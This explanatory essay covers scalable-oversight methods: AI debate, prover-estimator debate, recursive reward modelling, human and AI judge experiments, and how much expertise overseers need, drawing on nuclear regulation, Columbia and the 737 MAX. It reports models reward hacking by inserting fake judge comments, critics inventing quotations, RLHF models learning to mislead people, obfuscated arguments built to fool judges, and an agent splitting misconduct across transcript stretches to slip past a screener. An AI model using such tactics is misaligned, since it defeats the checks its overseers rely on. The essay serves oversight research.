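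The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the claim is true, a model that lies will usually lose to an opponent that exposes it, and training will favour honesty. Irving and colleagues describe the claim's truth as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

A debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument. Suppose one model submits a large change to a program and another challenges it. The critic says one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The author traces the function and says the value is right. The critic replies that one step calls a library that behaves differently than the author assumed, and the author cites the library's documentation. The critic then says the documentation describes a different version from the one installed. A person can check the version number in seconds, without understanding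 the rest of the change.

The judge must be able to trust the evidence that the debaters reveal. In an early experiment, a simple classifier identified 59.4% of handwritten digits correctly from six pixels. When two competing agents chose which pixels to show it, it got 88.9% right. The agents could pick misleading pixels but not invent them. Likewise, in a debate about a transcript, a program should confirm that every quoted line appears in the transcript.

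### What a limited judge can decide

The theory behind debate comes from *interactive proofs*, in which a verifier with little computing power questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. *Refereed Learning* (2025) traces the version with several provers, at least one of them honest, to work by Feige and others that began in the 1980s. A verifier with a single prover has to rely on random questions, much as Freivalds' test relies on random vectors, but when two provers compete, each has a reason to point out the other's errors.

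Counting prime numbers shows how much this can help. There are 78,498 primes below a million. Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are arguing about the count, and Alice says there are 78,499. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and her two figures must add up to her total, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob points to a wrong figure, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds, they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, and the judge tests it.

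A judge who can only check a proposed answer can decide only the problems in a class called NP. Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect debaters, the same judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long that takes. They present this as an analogy, since real models are not perfect debaters and people do not judge like algorithms.

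The judge also has to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a computation made of simple logical operations, each with two inputs. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob either accepts them all or names one that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's choice, the result Alice gave for it and the two inputs. For a million operations, this comes to 23 bits, 20 to identify the operation and three to check it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that every problem an efficient debate can decide needs only a logarithmic amount of reading.

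### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In each of these examples, the honest debater can locate the mistake. In *Debate update*, however, Barnes and Christiano describe debates about physics problems, with people as debaters and judges, where this was not always possible. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could say where. They call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

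Their simplest illustration uses a huge number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime without finding its factors, which could take far longer than any debate allows. The dishonest debater argues that the number is prime because it has no factors below some value *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to know which. Splitting the ranges again leaves the same problem, so the debate ends with a narrow range that almost certainly contains no factor, and the judge finds nothing wrong with the dishonest debater's claim about it.

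The judge cannot side with a debater just for claiming that a long argument has a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest debater can claim the same about a sound argument. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument in which the step they examine looks correct. Checking random steps helps only if the argument is short or the flaws are common.

Barnes and Christiano describe how to build these arguments. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. They argue that the claim is true and that it implies their answer, then defend the claim in the same way. After many rounds, they either are defending something true or have accumulated enough false assumptions to support almost anything. The researchers built such arguments for every physics question they studied.

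In a debate, the dishonest side chooses how to break up the argument and can pick pieces that the honest side has never worked out. Refereed delegation avoids this problem because both workers run the same program, so the honest one already knows the correct result of every step.

### Writing out the whole argument

One response is to stop debaters from relying on parts of an argument that they have not worked out. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest debater can always win in a manageable (polynomial) number of computational steps, even if the dishonest one uses exponentially more. These designs also cover AI systems whose behaviour is partly random, unlike the original proposal.

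In return, the debaters have to write out a complete argument in steps that a person could judge, though the judge reads only a small part of it. In the programming example, the author would have to document how every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any reasonable criticism in advance. The method assumes that such an argument exists and is short enough for a model to produce. A model that reached its answer from experience or a learned shortcut may not be able to provide one.

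### Putting probabilities on the parts

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which the debaters don't have to write out the whole argument. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true, without having to find the false one. Alice then chooses a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one a person can judge. Alice gains or loses depending on how far Bob's estimate was from the truth and whether she got the direction right.

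Suppose Alice hides one false claim among ten, and neither she nor Bob knows which it is. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average the hidden flaw earns her nothing in that round. If all ten claims are true and Alice knows it, she gains whenever Bob's estimate is below 100%.

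The method assumes that an honest prover can break a true claim into parts whose answers it knows. It also requires the argument to be *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the parts do not add up to a large doubt about the whole. Formally, if each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε, where ρ is fairly small.

For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and the claim is that most studies did. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. Here ρ is 4, since a one-in-four chance of error in each favourable study could be enough to make the conclusion certainly wrong. In a chain of 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100, so a 1% chance of error in each step could be enough.

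A prover with a true but unstable argument will lose. This is the safer kind of mistake, but it means the method guards against obfuscated arguments partly by rejecting some sound ones. Bob's work also grows very quickly with the number of claims he has to consider at once. For ten claims, the guarantee multiplies his computation by about a billion, so Alice has to split her argument into only a few parts at a time. The proof was also hard to check. The paper needed a correction to its main theorem, published in July 2026, after three of its authors found that the original definition of stability did not work.

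### Amplification and recursive reward modelling

Debate is one form of *recursive oversight*, in which AI systems help check other AI systems while people check some part of the chain. Another is *iterated amplification*, which Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gets copies of a model to answer them and combines the answers. Developers then train a new model to give the combined answer directly, and the person uses copies of that model for still harder questions. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares debate with the related idea of factored cognition, in which a person splits a task into parts that each take a manageable time.

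In *recursive reward modelling*, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in the same year, people train models to help them evaluate other models' work. They use the resulting judgements to train a more capable model, which then helps them evaluate the next one. OpenAI's models for critiquing summaries and code were early steps in this direction.

Errors can build up quickly in these chains. Suppose an answer depends on 20 smaller ones, all of which must be right, and each is independently right 99% of the time. The whole answer is then right 82% of the time. If each of the 20 depends on 20 more that are right 99% of the time, the final answer is right less than 2% of the time. An overseer can reduce these errors by asking for several independent answers to each question, but this doesn't help if the answers share the same mistake.

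Splitting the work can also hide errors. A screener might divide a long transcript into 100 stretches and ask a model whether each contains misconduct. If an agent copies a password in stretch 3 and uses it in stretch 70, both stretches may look innocent. In recursive reward modelling, an error can spread to the next model. If the models helping people evaluate overlook altered logs, people will reward a model that alters logs, and that model may be no better at pointing out such changes when it becomes a helper. People therefore need to check some answers themselves at every level.

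Debate needs fewer separate judgements because the judge rules on only one line of argument. But the whole result then depends on that ruling, and a dishonest debater will steer towards a point the judge is likely to get wrong.

### Experiments with human judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, describe the results of earlier debate experiments as mixed. Debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. When judges had the same information as the debaters, they often did just as well by answering the question directly.

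In their own experiments, the researchers had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue over statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The 507 non-expert participants each took part in only one debate or consultation, and chose between a true and a false statement before and after it. The researchers arranged for about half to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

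Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% when people judged a debate alone. When a single model argued unopposed for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The improvement under debate is encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages imply that the debate group had about 92 people, too few to rule out that they were still only guessing after reading the debate.

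Combining several people's verdicts gave more accurate results. Weighting votes by each judge's confidence raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. The most confident judges were right 75% of the time, but they made only about a quarter of the judgements. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, so an overseer who uses several judges should probably collect their verdicts separately.

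People also respond to how a debater argues. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories. In some debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: repeating information from early in the debate to fix it in the judge's mind, committing logical fallacies, using professional-sounding jargon or writing more. The tricks moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

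That figure probably overstates the effect of a typical attempt, because the researchers kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one of six AI judges. But it might understate what a model trained specifically to win over human judges could achieve. The study was too small to show which of the four tricks worked.

### Experiments with AI judges

For most routine checks, the judge would have to be another AI model. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a false belief, debate didn't correct the belief, and the model's accuracy fell from 13% to 8%.

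*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. The study tested five pairs of models on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model proposed an answer, a second copy of it agreed or disagreed, and the weaker model judged whether the answer was right. For comparison, the first model also defended its answer unopposed.

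The critic helped the judge in three of the five pairs, by 14 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting wrong answers it would otherwise have accepted. In these pairs the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs the critic was no better than the judge, and after hearing from the critic, the judge checked the answer itself much less often and tended just to summarise what each side had said.

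Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but an overseer can test both conditions on items with known answers before relying on a critic. Further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable benefit, so a single critique may be enough when nobody is training the models to win. Elasky and colleagues also cite evidence that debate succeeds less often as the debaters become more capable relative to the judge.

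One-sided explanations are a particular risk. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that 14 AI judges that handle both images and text were about 13 percentage points less likely to reject a wrong answer when it came with a plausible explanation. Explanations written to persuade misled them no more than plain ones did. This is a good reason to give judges an opposing view, although the experiment did not test whether that would help.

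### Training against an opponent

A checker that works on ordinary answers may fail once a model has trained over thousands of attempts to get its approval. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether an opponent helps here. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve difficult mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judging its solutions without seeing the correct answers. In the debate version, they also trained the same model to act as a critic, with a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

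Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge itself. About 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the model kept most of its accuracy. At their best, the models solved 74.7% of new problems with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

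The two-point difference at the peak is small. The steadier accuracy matters more, because an overseer without the correct answers could not tell when to stop training. The gain also seems to depend on training the critic alongside the model, since using critics that did not learn was no better than using none.

One version of the critic's instructions required it to confirm correct solutions, but objecting brought it more reward, and by the end of training it rarely conceded. Its objection alone is therefore not evidence that a solution is wrong. In early tests the critic won almost every debate by writing very long arguments, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to between 50 and 150 words. The limit kept the debates balanced but may have left too little room to explain subtle errors.

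When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic bluffed and invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted its claims. Letting the other side reply made up for much of the judge's weakness. An overseer could block invented quotations more simply by having a program check every quotation against the solution.

### Which safety work can use these methods

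Refereed delegation works for long computations with an exact specification, such as training runs, large simulations and repeated runs of the same AI screener. Like any rerun, it can confirm that a screener gave a label, but not that the label was right. Debate extends the idea to deductive arguments and code, where an opponent can point to a step that doesn't follow or an input that makes the program fail.

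This method also fits some questions about the 10,000 transcripts. An opposing model rewarded for finding misconduct has to cite a passage that the staff can check. Suppose it cites the line where an agent used a password. The defender cites an earlier message that gave permission, and the opponent replies that the permission was for a different server. The staff can settle this dispute by reading two short passages. If most disputes were this narrow, the staff could probably rule on all 575 of the AI checker's flags in the time it takes to read 300 transcripts. Many passages will need more context, as METR's investigators found. If the opponent finds nothing, the overseer still has to ask how thoroughly it searched.

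Buhl and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline a more ambitious use of debate, as the basis for arguing that an AI agent doing research inside a company will not sabotage it. The argument depends on four claims: the agent has become good at debate, success at debate means that it is mostly honest, it stays honest after release, and its remaining errors are tolerable. Kenton and colleagues found some support for debate as a way of training models, but they measured correct answers to mathematics problems and left deception and scheming to future work.

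Debate is not yet a dependable way to settle questions that require weighing uncertain evidence, such as whether a set of tests shows that a model is safe to release. The judge can't settle such a question by looking up one final fact, a persuasive case is harder to tell from a sound one, and pieces of evidence that share a source can't be judged one at a time. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check. An overseer can still learn from hearing both sides, but needs to know enough about the subject to weigh the arguments.

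## How much expertise the overseer must keep

Checks other than debate also depend on the overseer's own knowledge. Somebody has to define misconduct, write the known answers and decide whether a flagged passage shows a stolen password. AI researchers disagree about how much of this the overseer itself needs to understand. Regulators and accident investigators have faced the same question with reactors, spacecraft and airliners.

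### The client who cannot judge the work

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) that the client's own ignorance is the main obstacle to delegating research. He begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven mutually perpendicular red lines, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. On a flat page, at most two lines can be mutually perpendicular. The expert tries to explain that the request is impossible, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

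A client like this can end up with bad work in several ways. The expert may hand over something that looks right and hide its problems. The client and expert may misunderstand each other without realizing it. Even an honest expert who ignores the muddled request and does something sensible may guess wrong about what the client wanted. The client often won't notice that the work is bad, so trial and error doesn't help.

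In Wentworth's main AI example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has proposed. A colleague inspects the model's internals and finds that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question, not trying to deceive anyone, so their boss trusts the answer. But that kind of prediction is no evidence about the plan, so ruling out deception gave the boss no reason to trust the answer. Staff could make a similar mistake with the 10,000 transcripts if they confirmed that an AI screener was reporting honestly but didn't check whether the text it received included the agents' commands.

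A client who pays someone else to check the work still has to recognise a good checker. Wentworth thinks a clueless client is at least as likely to hire someone equally clueless, or someone happy to hide problems, as a real expert. With AI, the client chooses which behaviour to reward, and can't reliably reward expert reasoning without being able to recognise it.

The argument holds even if only one property of the work is hard to check, as long as safety depends on that property and the client can't see it.

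The chance that a promising-looking research proposal would work depends on how it was chosen. Suppose that 2²⁰⁰ possible proposals would look promising to a reviewer, and that 2¹⁰⁰ of them would work. A system that picked at random from the promising ones would have a one in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of picking one that works. Human researchers would face the same odds if they picked at random, but they produce sound proposals because they are trying to be right as well as convincing. A reviewer with more time, knowledge and help from critics would also find fewer bad proposals promising.

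Wentworth expects partial knowledge to help. In his example, a boss who had thought about failures other than deception would be more likely, though not certain, to spot the mistake. He advises anyone who hopes to delegate alignment research to learn more about alignment first.

### The case that checking is easier

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original proposal for AI debate, is much more optimistic. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, he writes that in research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He gives little argument for this claim and says it isn't central to his own plans.

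The best support for the view that an overseer can check work they couldn't do themselves comes from ordinary working life. A company can tell whether its payroll software pays people correctly without being able to write the software, and most office work depends on people accepting analysis that they didn't do and perhaps couldn't have done. A review posted below *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* adds that if checking were no easier than doing, someone with a correct solution to alignment would be no better at convincing others than someone with a wrong one. Science would hardly work if that were true. The reviewer concludes that a cautious overseer could get some value from delegating alignment research, but worries that a reckless company would follow its AI's reckless advice.

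Wentworth replies in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) that delegation already works badly and people don't notice. He expects that if he researched a random object in his house, he would usually find faults that make his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't see. A commenter answers that shoppers have limited time and only need something that improves their lives. Most people who buy a mediocre fridge would have built a worse one themselves.

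That answer works for fridges because an unnoticed fault does limited harm. Checking can be far easier than doing the work and still miss the fault that matters. The two sides are mostly addressing different questions, since Christiano compares the effort of checking with the effort of doing, while Wentworth is concerned with whether the check succeeds. Wentworth still sees a significant chance of successfully outsourcing most alignment work to AI, although he doesn't expect it to usually work.

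### Which tasks fit which argument

Christiano's claim holds best when the checker can directly test what the worker hands over, and Wentworth's when the client doesn't know what to ask for or the finished work doesn't contain the evidence.

| Task | Checking compared with doing | What the checker must already know |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a jailbreak | Far quicker | Which requests the model should refuse |
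| Proving a theorem in Lean | Far quicker | Whether the formal statement means what it should |
| Writing part of an app | Quicker for visible faults, perhaps not for hidden security holes | How attackers exploit code |
| Marking a transcript "misconduct" | Quicker, because the screener cites lines | The definition of misconduct |
| Marking a transcript "clean" | About as slow | Kinds of misconduct the screener may have overlooked |
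| Defining misconduct | Perhaps as hard | How agents cause harm, including ways nobody has listed |

Wentworth gives an even harder case in the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. A hundred workers each build one part of an expensive product that the company can't test as a whole, and a single bad part makes it fail. When it fails, the worker who built a connector may never learn whether it was the cause. Safety work can have the same problem when a company relies on many separate safeguards and can't easily tell from an incident which one failed.

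Both arguments can also be right about the same task if one is about the effort of each check and the other is about the effort of learning how to check. Cryptographers can test a new cipher against known attacks fairly quickly, but only because their field spent decades discovering those attacks. An overseer who counts only the hours spent on each check will therefore underestimate the expertise it needs.

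In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith suggests starting with the easier tasks. He is most optimistic about automating research that people can evaluate by experiment or formal methods, and hopes the results will help with conceptual research. He also takes some comfort that other sciences have similar evaluation problems, so many people will work on solving them. But he warns that the stakes may be lower in those fields and that the solutions may come too late for alignment.

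### The intelligent customer

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has to decide how much expertise is enough. The companies it licenses to run nuclear sites hire contractors for design, construction and safety analysis, but they can't hand over responsibility for safety. Under ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), a guide for its inspectors, each company must be an *intelligent customer*, an organisation able to specify, supervise and judge the work it buys. It must be able to:

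- recognise when and where it needs work done
- specify the work
- understand and set suitable standards for it
- supervise and control it
- evaluate the result and decide whether to accept it

ONR's example resembles the dispute about alignment research. When contractors prepare a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a plant is safe), the company must be able to confirm that they are qualified and that their method, data and assumptions are right. Its staff must understand the limits of the analysis and challenge it, and they should be able to lead the presentation of the argument. They don't need the expertise to do the detailed analysis themselves.

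ONR thus accepts that a company can judge contracted work it couldn't have done itself, but expects the company to do far more than read the conclusion. How closely the company supervises a contractor depends on the risk and the contractor's record. The company's board is the final intelligent customer and should be trained for that role, so the company can't leave all the understanding to junior specialists.

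According to the guide, decisions about contractors contributed directly to several accidents and near misses, including the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in England and the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. The guide doesn't compare companies that kept more expertise with those that kept less, so it is better evidence of what an experienced regulator thinks prudent than of how many experts an organisation needs.

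### Who counts as in-house

ONR uses the term *core safety capability* for the knowledge, experience and people that a company must keep in-house to stay in control of safety at all times. It includes the people who act as intelligent customer, and those responsible for knowing why the plant's design is safe and for keeping it safe. The company must identify these posts, plan for staff leaving, and give special attention to any skill that only one person has.

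ONR considers direct employment the most secure arrangement but doesn't always insist on it. Embedded contractors may count towards core safety capability and act as intelligent customer if they go through the company's own induction and competence checks, train and work under its procedures and culture, and need no more supervision than employees. The company must also show that it will have enough competent people at all times, whatever their contracts.

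The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) always treats the firm that designed a new reactor as an outside resource, even though that firm may know more about the plant than anyone else. ONR expects the company that will operate the plant to take over the designer's knowledge during construction. An AI developer might apply the same rule to a model that designs its safety tests. However good the model is, the developer's staff should come to understand the tests well enough to question them.

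Companies can also lose expertise gradually. ONR's *LC36* (2021), an inspection guide to the licence condition on staffing, requires a company to assess any reorganisation that might affect safety, and ONR can order the company to stop. Inspectors watch for "salami slicing", in which a company splits a large change into small ones and assesses each separately. An AI developer that replaces its reviewers with agents one team at a time could easily do this without intending to.

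### NASA before the Columbia accident

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. Foam from the external fuel tank had damaged a wing during launch. The official investigation board examined both the damage and how NASA supervised its contractors.

NASA had cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s, the journalist Graham Warwick reported. It had also handed much of the shuttle's operation to a contractor, United Space Alliance. The board found that Kennedy Space Center, which prepared the shuttles for launch, then reduced its mandatory government inspections by more than 80%. Between 1990 and 2002, Marshall Space Flight Center cut government inspections from 49,000 to 13,700 and contractors' inspections from 821,000 to 461,000.

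NASA learned little from the inspections that remained. Between October 2000 and March 2003, inspectors at Kennedy recorded only 20 rejections in 141,127 inspections, about one in 7,000. Managers had discouraged them from rejecting work and told them to help the contractor fix it instead, which left no record of the fault. The board didn't believe the rate. Some parts stamped "ground test only" had flown in space. A review of about 16,500 maintenance documents found 310 cases of unfinished steps, although the paperwork normally went through at least three layers of checking.

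NASA also relaxed its own standards. Tests before Columbia's last launch showed that some of the rings attaching the boosters to the fuel tank were too weak. To keep to the schedule, the chair of a meeting lowered the required safety factor from 1.4 to 1.25 after a short briefing, without a full technical review. An inspector who checked the rings against the new standard could have passed them honestly.

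The board blamed the Columbia accident on much more than inspections. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* (2003) lists politics, budgets, schedule pressure and complacent managers among the causes. Board member John Logsdon said NASA had mistakenly treated the shuttle as a mature system, and so handed over its operation and reduced safety oversight. According to the executive summary published by Spaceflight Now, the board wanted an independent technical authority with full control over requirements and exceptions to them.

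The board described the problems in maintenance and quality assurance as unrelated to the Columbia accident, though serious enough to contribute to another. The weak rings didn't cause the accident either. The inspection figures are good evidence that an overseer can lose sight of a contractor's work while its records look excellent, but they don't show that 49,000 inspections at Marshall would have saved Columbia. The board asked NASA to take statistical samples of the contractor's work and review which inspections it needed, rather than restore them all.

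### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had new flight control software, called MCAS, that could automatically push the plane's nose down. It did so after malfunctions in two planes, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the plane under a system that lets a manufacturer's employees approve parts of a design on the government's behalf.

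By 2016, the FAA had delegated 87% of the 737 Max's certification to Boeing, including the plans that covered the MCAS flight-control software, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. World of Aviation reported that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had only 47 employees.

A 2021 audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes*, found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first 737 MAX crash. The FAA's guidance dealt poorly with new technology in existing aircraft, and its engineers struggled to combine certification with oversight. The delegation system also didn't ensure that the Boeing staff who gave approvals were independent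 enough.

Part of the problem was that the FAA lacked the expertise and staff to oversee Boeing's approvers, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). The article adds that FAA officials hadn't received details of design changes. A congressional investigation also found that information was missing. According to Business Jet Traveler, a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA raised concerns inside the company in 2016 but didn't pass them on to the agency.

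The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed the 737 Max crashes on faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and grossly insufficient FAA oversight. The report, written by the committee's majority staff, also found that the plane complied with the FAA's standards and was still unsafe (CBS News, *House panel blasts Boeing and FAA over fatal 737 Max crashes*). Checking more of the plane against the same standards would not have solved the problem.

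None of this shows how much the FAA should have delegated. We can't tell from the 87% figure what would have happened at 50%, and more FAA engineers might still have missed a danger that Boeing didn't disclose. FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX* reports that an expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary defended delegation and warned that radical changes could undermine the collaboration and expertise behind aviation's safety record. Boeing's engineers knew the plane best, so taking work away from them could have made the checks worse.

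Rebuilding oversight has been slow. Congress passed a law in December 2020 to strengthen staffing in the FAA division that oversees Boeing. Nearly four years later, the Department of Transportation OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) still found the FAA's processes ineffective, though that audit covered how Boeing builds planes, not how it designs them.

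### Experiments on the gap

Experiments can isolate the effect of expertise better than accident inquiries can. *GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) is a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written partly to study how people could supervise models that know more than they do. Guessing would give a score of 25%. Experts in the relevant field scored 65%, while skilled people from other fields scored 34%, even though they spent over half an hour per question on average and could search the web.

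Help from a model can close part of the gap. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues found that non-experts who answered difficult questions with an unreliable chatbot did substantially better than the chatbot alone or people working without it. The researchers used the correct answers only at the end, to score the results. An overseer could copy this design by having its few experts judge a small set of transcripts, then measuring how closely ordinary staff with an AI assistant match the experts' judgments.

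*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested what happens when models are trained on human approval. After the models were trained this way, people who had only a few minutes per answer were more likely to accept wrong ones, by 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and 18 points for programming problems. The models had become more convincing without becoming better at the tasks. People with more time or expertise might have accepted fewer wrong answers, but the experiment suggests that training can make a worker's output harder to check even when its ability stays the same.

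In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how quickly oversight fails as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees grows. They had stronger and weaker AI models play four games in which one side represents the overseer, and measured ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A player rated 400 points above another should win about ten games in 11. With a 400-point gap in general ability, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 52% in debate, 14% in the deception game Mafia, 10% in finding a backdoor hidden in code and 9% in a war game.

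The exact percentages come from curves fitted to games between AI models, so they don't predict how a team of people would do with transcripts. The differences between the games are more informative. At the same gap in ability, the overseer was about five times as likely to succeed in debate as in finding a backdoor, though it still failed nearly half the time in debate. An overseer that is falling behind its workers can therefore improve its chances by choosing how they have to present their work.

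### Whether outsiders can fill the gap

A company that lacks experts could bring in outside ones. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff would get access similar to employees'. It compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, covers Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These assessors work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

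This access is closer to what METR said outsiders would need in order to tell whether a model had learned to hide misbehaviour. An outsider may also notice a bad definition that everyone in the company has got used to, and can report it to people whose bonuses don't depend on the release date.

Embedded assessors would probably not count as core safety capability under ONR's rules. Embedded contractors count because they work as part of the company, under its procedures and culture, while embedded assessors are useful largely because they work outside them. If Anthropic relied on METR's staff to define its tests and approve the results, the staff would lose some of their independence, much as Boeing's employees had divided loyalties when they approved designs for the FAA. The assessors could also leave, and Anthropic would then have nobody who understood the work.

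Each company also needs to be an intelligent customer for the assessors' findings. Someone there has to decide whether a criticism is right, what to change and whether the change worked. The six assessors at Anthropic can't look at everything, and the scope agreed at OpenAI may leave out things neither side thought to include. METR works with both companies, so a blind spot in its methods could affect both. The arrangements are only weeks old, so there is little evidence yet of how well they work.

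Outsiders can therefore help a lot in finding what the overseer has missed, and they can teach its staff. But they are a poor replacement for staff who understand the work, because without such staff the overseer would have no way to judge the outsiders.

### A minimum for the overseer

ONR's guide sets no minimum for AI safety work, and neither do the accident inquiries or the experiments. The following list is an inference from them. An overseer should keep enough expertise to do five things itself:

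- write the specification
- draw the sample
- settle disputed items
- redo one piece of the work from start to finish
- refuse the work

Writing the specification comes first because later checks can't make up for a wrong standard. The 737 MAX complied with the FAA's rules and was still unsafe. An AI model can suggest kinds of misconduct to include in the specification, but the overseer's staff have to understand why each is there and notice what is missing.

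Drawing the sample takes less skill than the other tasks, but the overseer should still do it itself, because a worker who chooses which transcripts the staff read can steer them away from the bad ones. Settling disputes takes much more skill. The staff must be able to give reasons for their rulings that a competent screener would accept, and to say when a case is too uncertain to label confidently.

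The fourth ability is stricter than ONR's rule in one respect, because ONR doesn't expect customers to be able to do all the detailed analysis. But the overseer needs to redo only a small piece, and can choose one it is able to do. Redoing it from the raw logs to the final label will expose steps the instructions leave out, such as running a program that cuts off long transcripts. It also gives the overseer's staff a realistic idea of how long careful work takes. If they can't complete even an easy piece, they probably don't understand the work well enough to accept the rest.

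An overseer needs authority as well as knowledge to refuse work. Inspectors at Kennedy were formally allowed to reject work, but their managers discouraged them from doing so. An overseer needs a named person who can refuse the work, and enough time and money left for a second screening. Otherwise the overseer will accept the work to meet the release date, even if it is inadequate.

### Staff hours for 10,000 transcripts

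These abilities take time that a plan for 300 readings leaves out. The estimates below assume that each transcript takes half an hour to read and that one in ten leads to a dispute or leaves the reader unsure.

| Task | How the staff do it | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Write the specification | Two people spend eight hours each drafting it, both try it on the same 20 transcripts, and each spends two hours revising | 40 |
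| Draw the sample | One person confirms that the archive is complete and makes the random draw | 4 |
| Read the sample | 300 transcripts at half an hour each | 150 |
| Settle disputed items | Two people spend an hour each on 30 transcripts | 60 |
| Redo one piece | One person takes 20 transcripts from raw logs to final labels, at an hour and a half each | 30 |
| Accept or refuse | Two people spend eight hours each reviewing the evidence and writing down their reasons | 16 |
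| Total | | 300 |

Two people could do this in about four weeks. The work would take 6% of the 5,000 hours needed to read the whole archive, but twice as long as the 300 readings alone. One person could put in the same hours, but would have nobody to argue with over disputed items and nobody to take over if they left.

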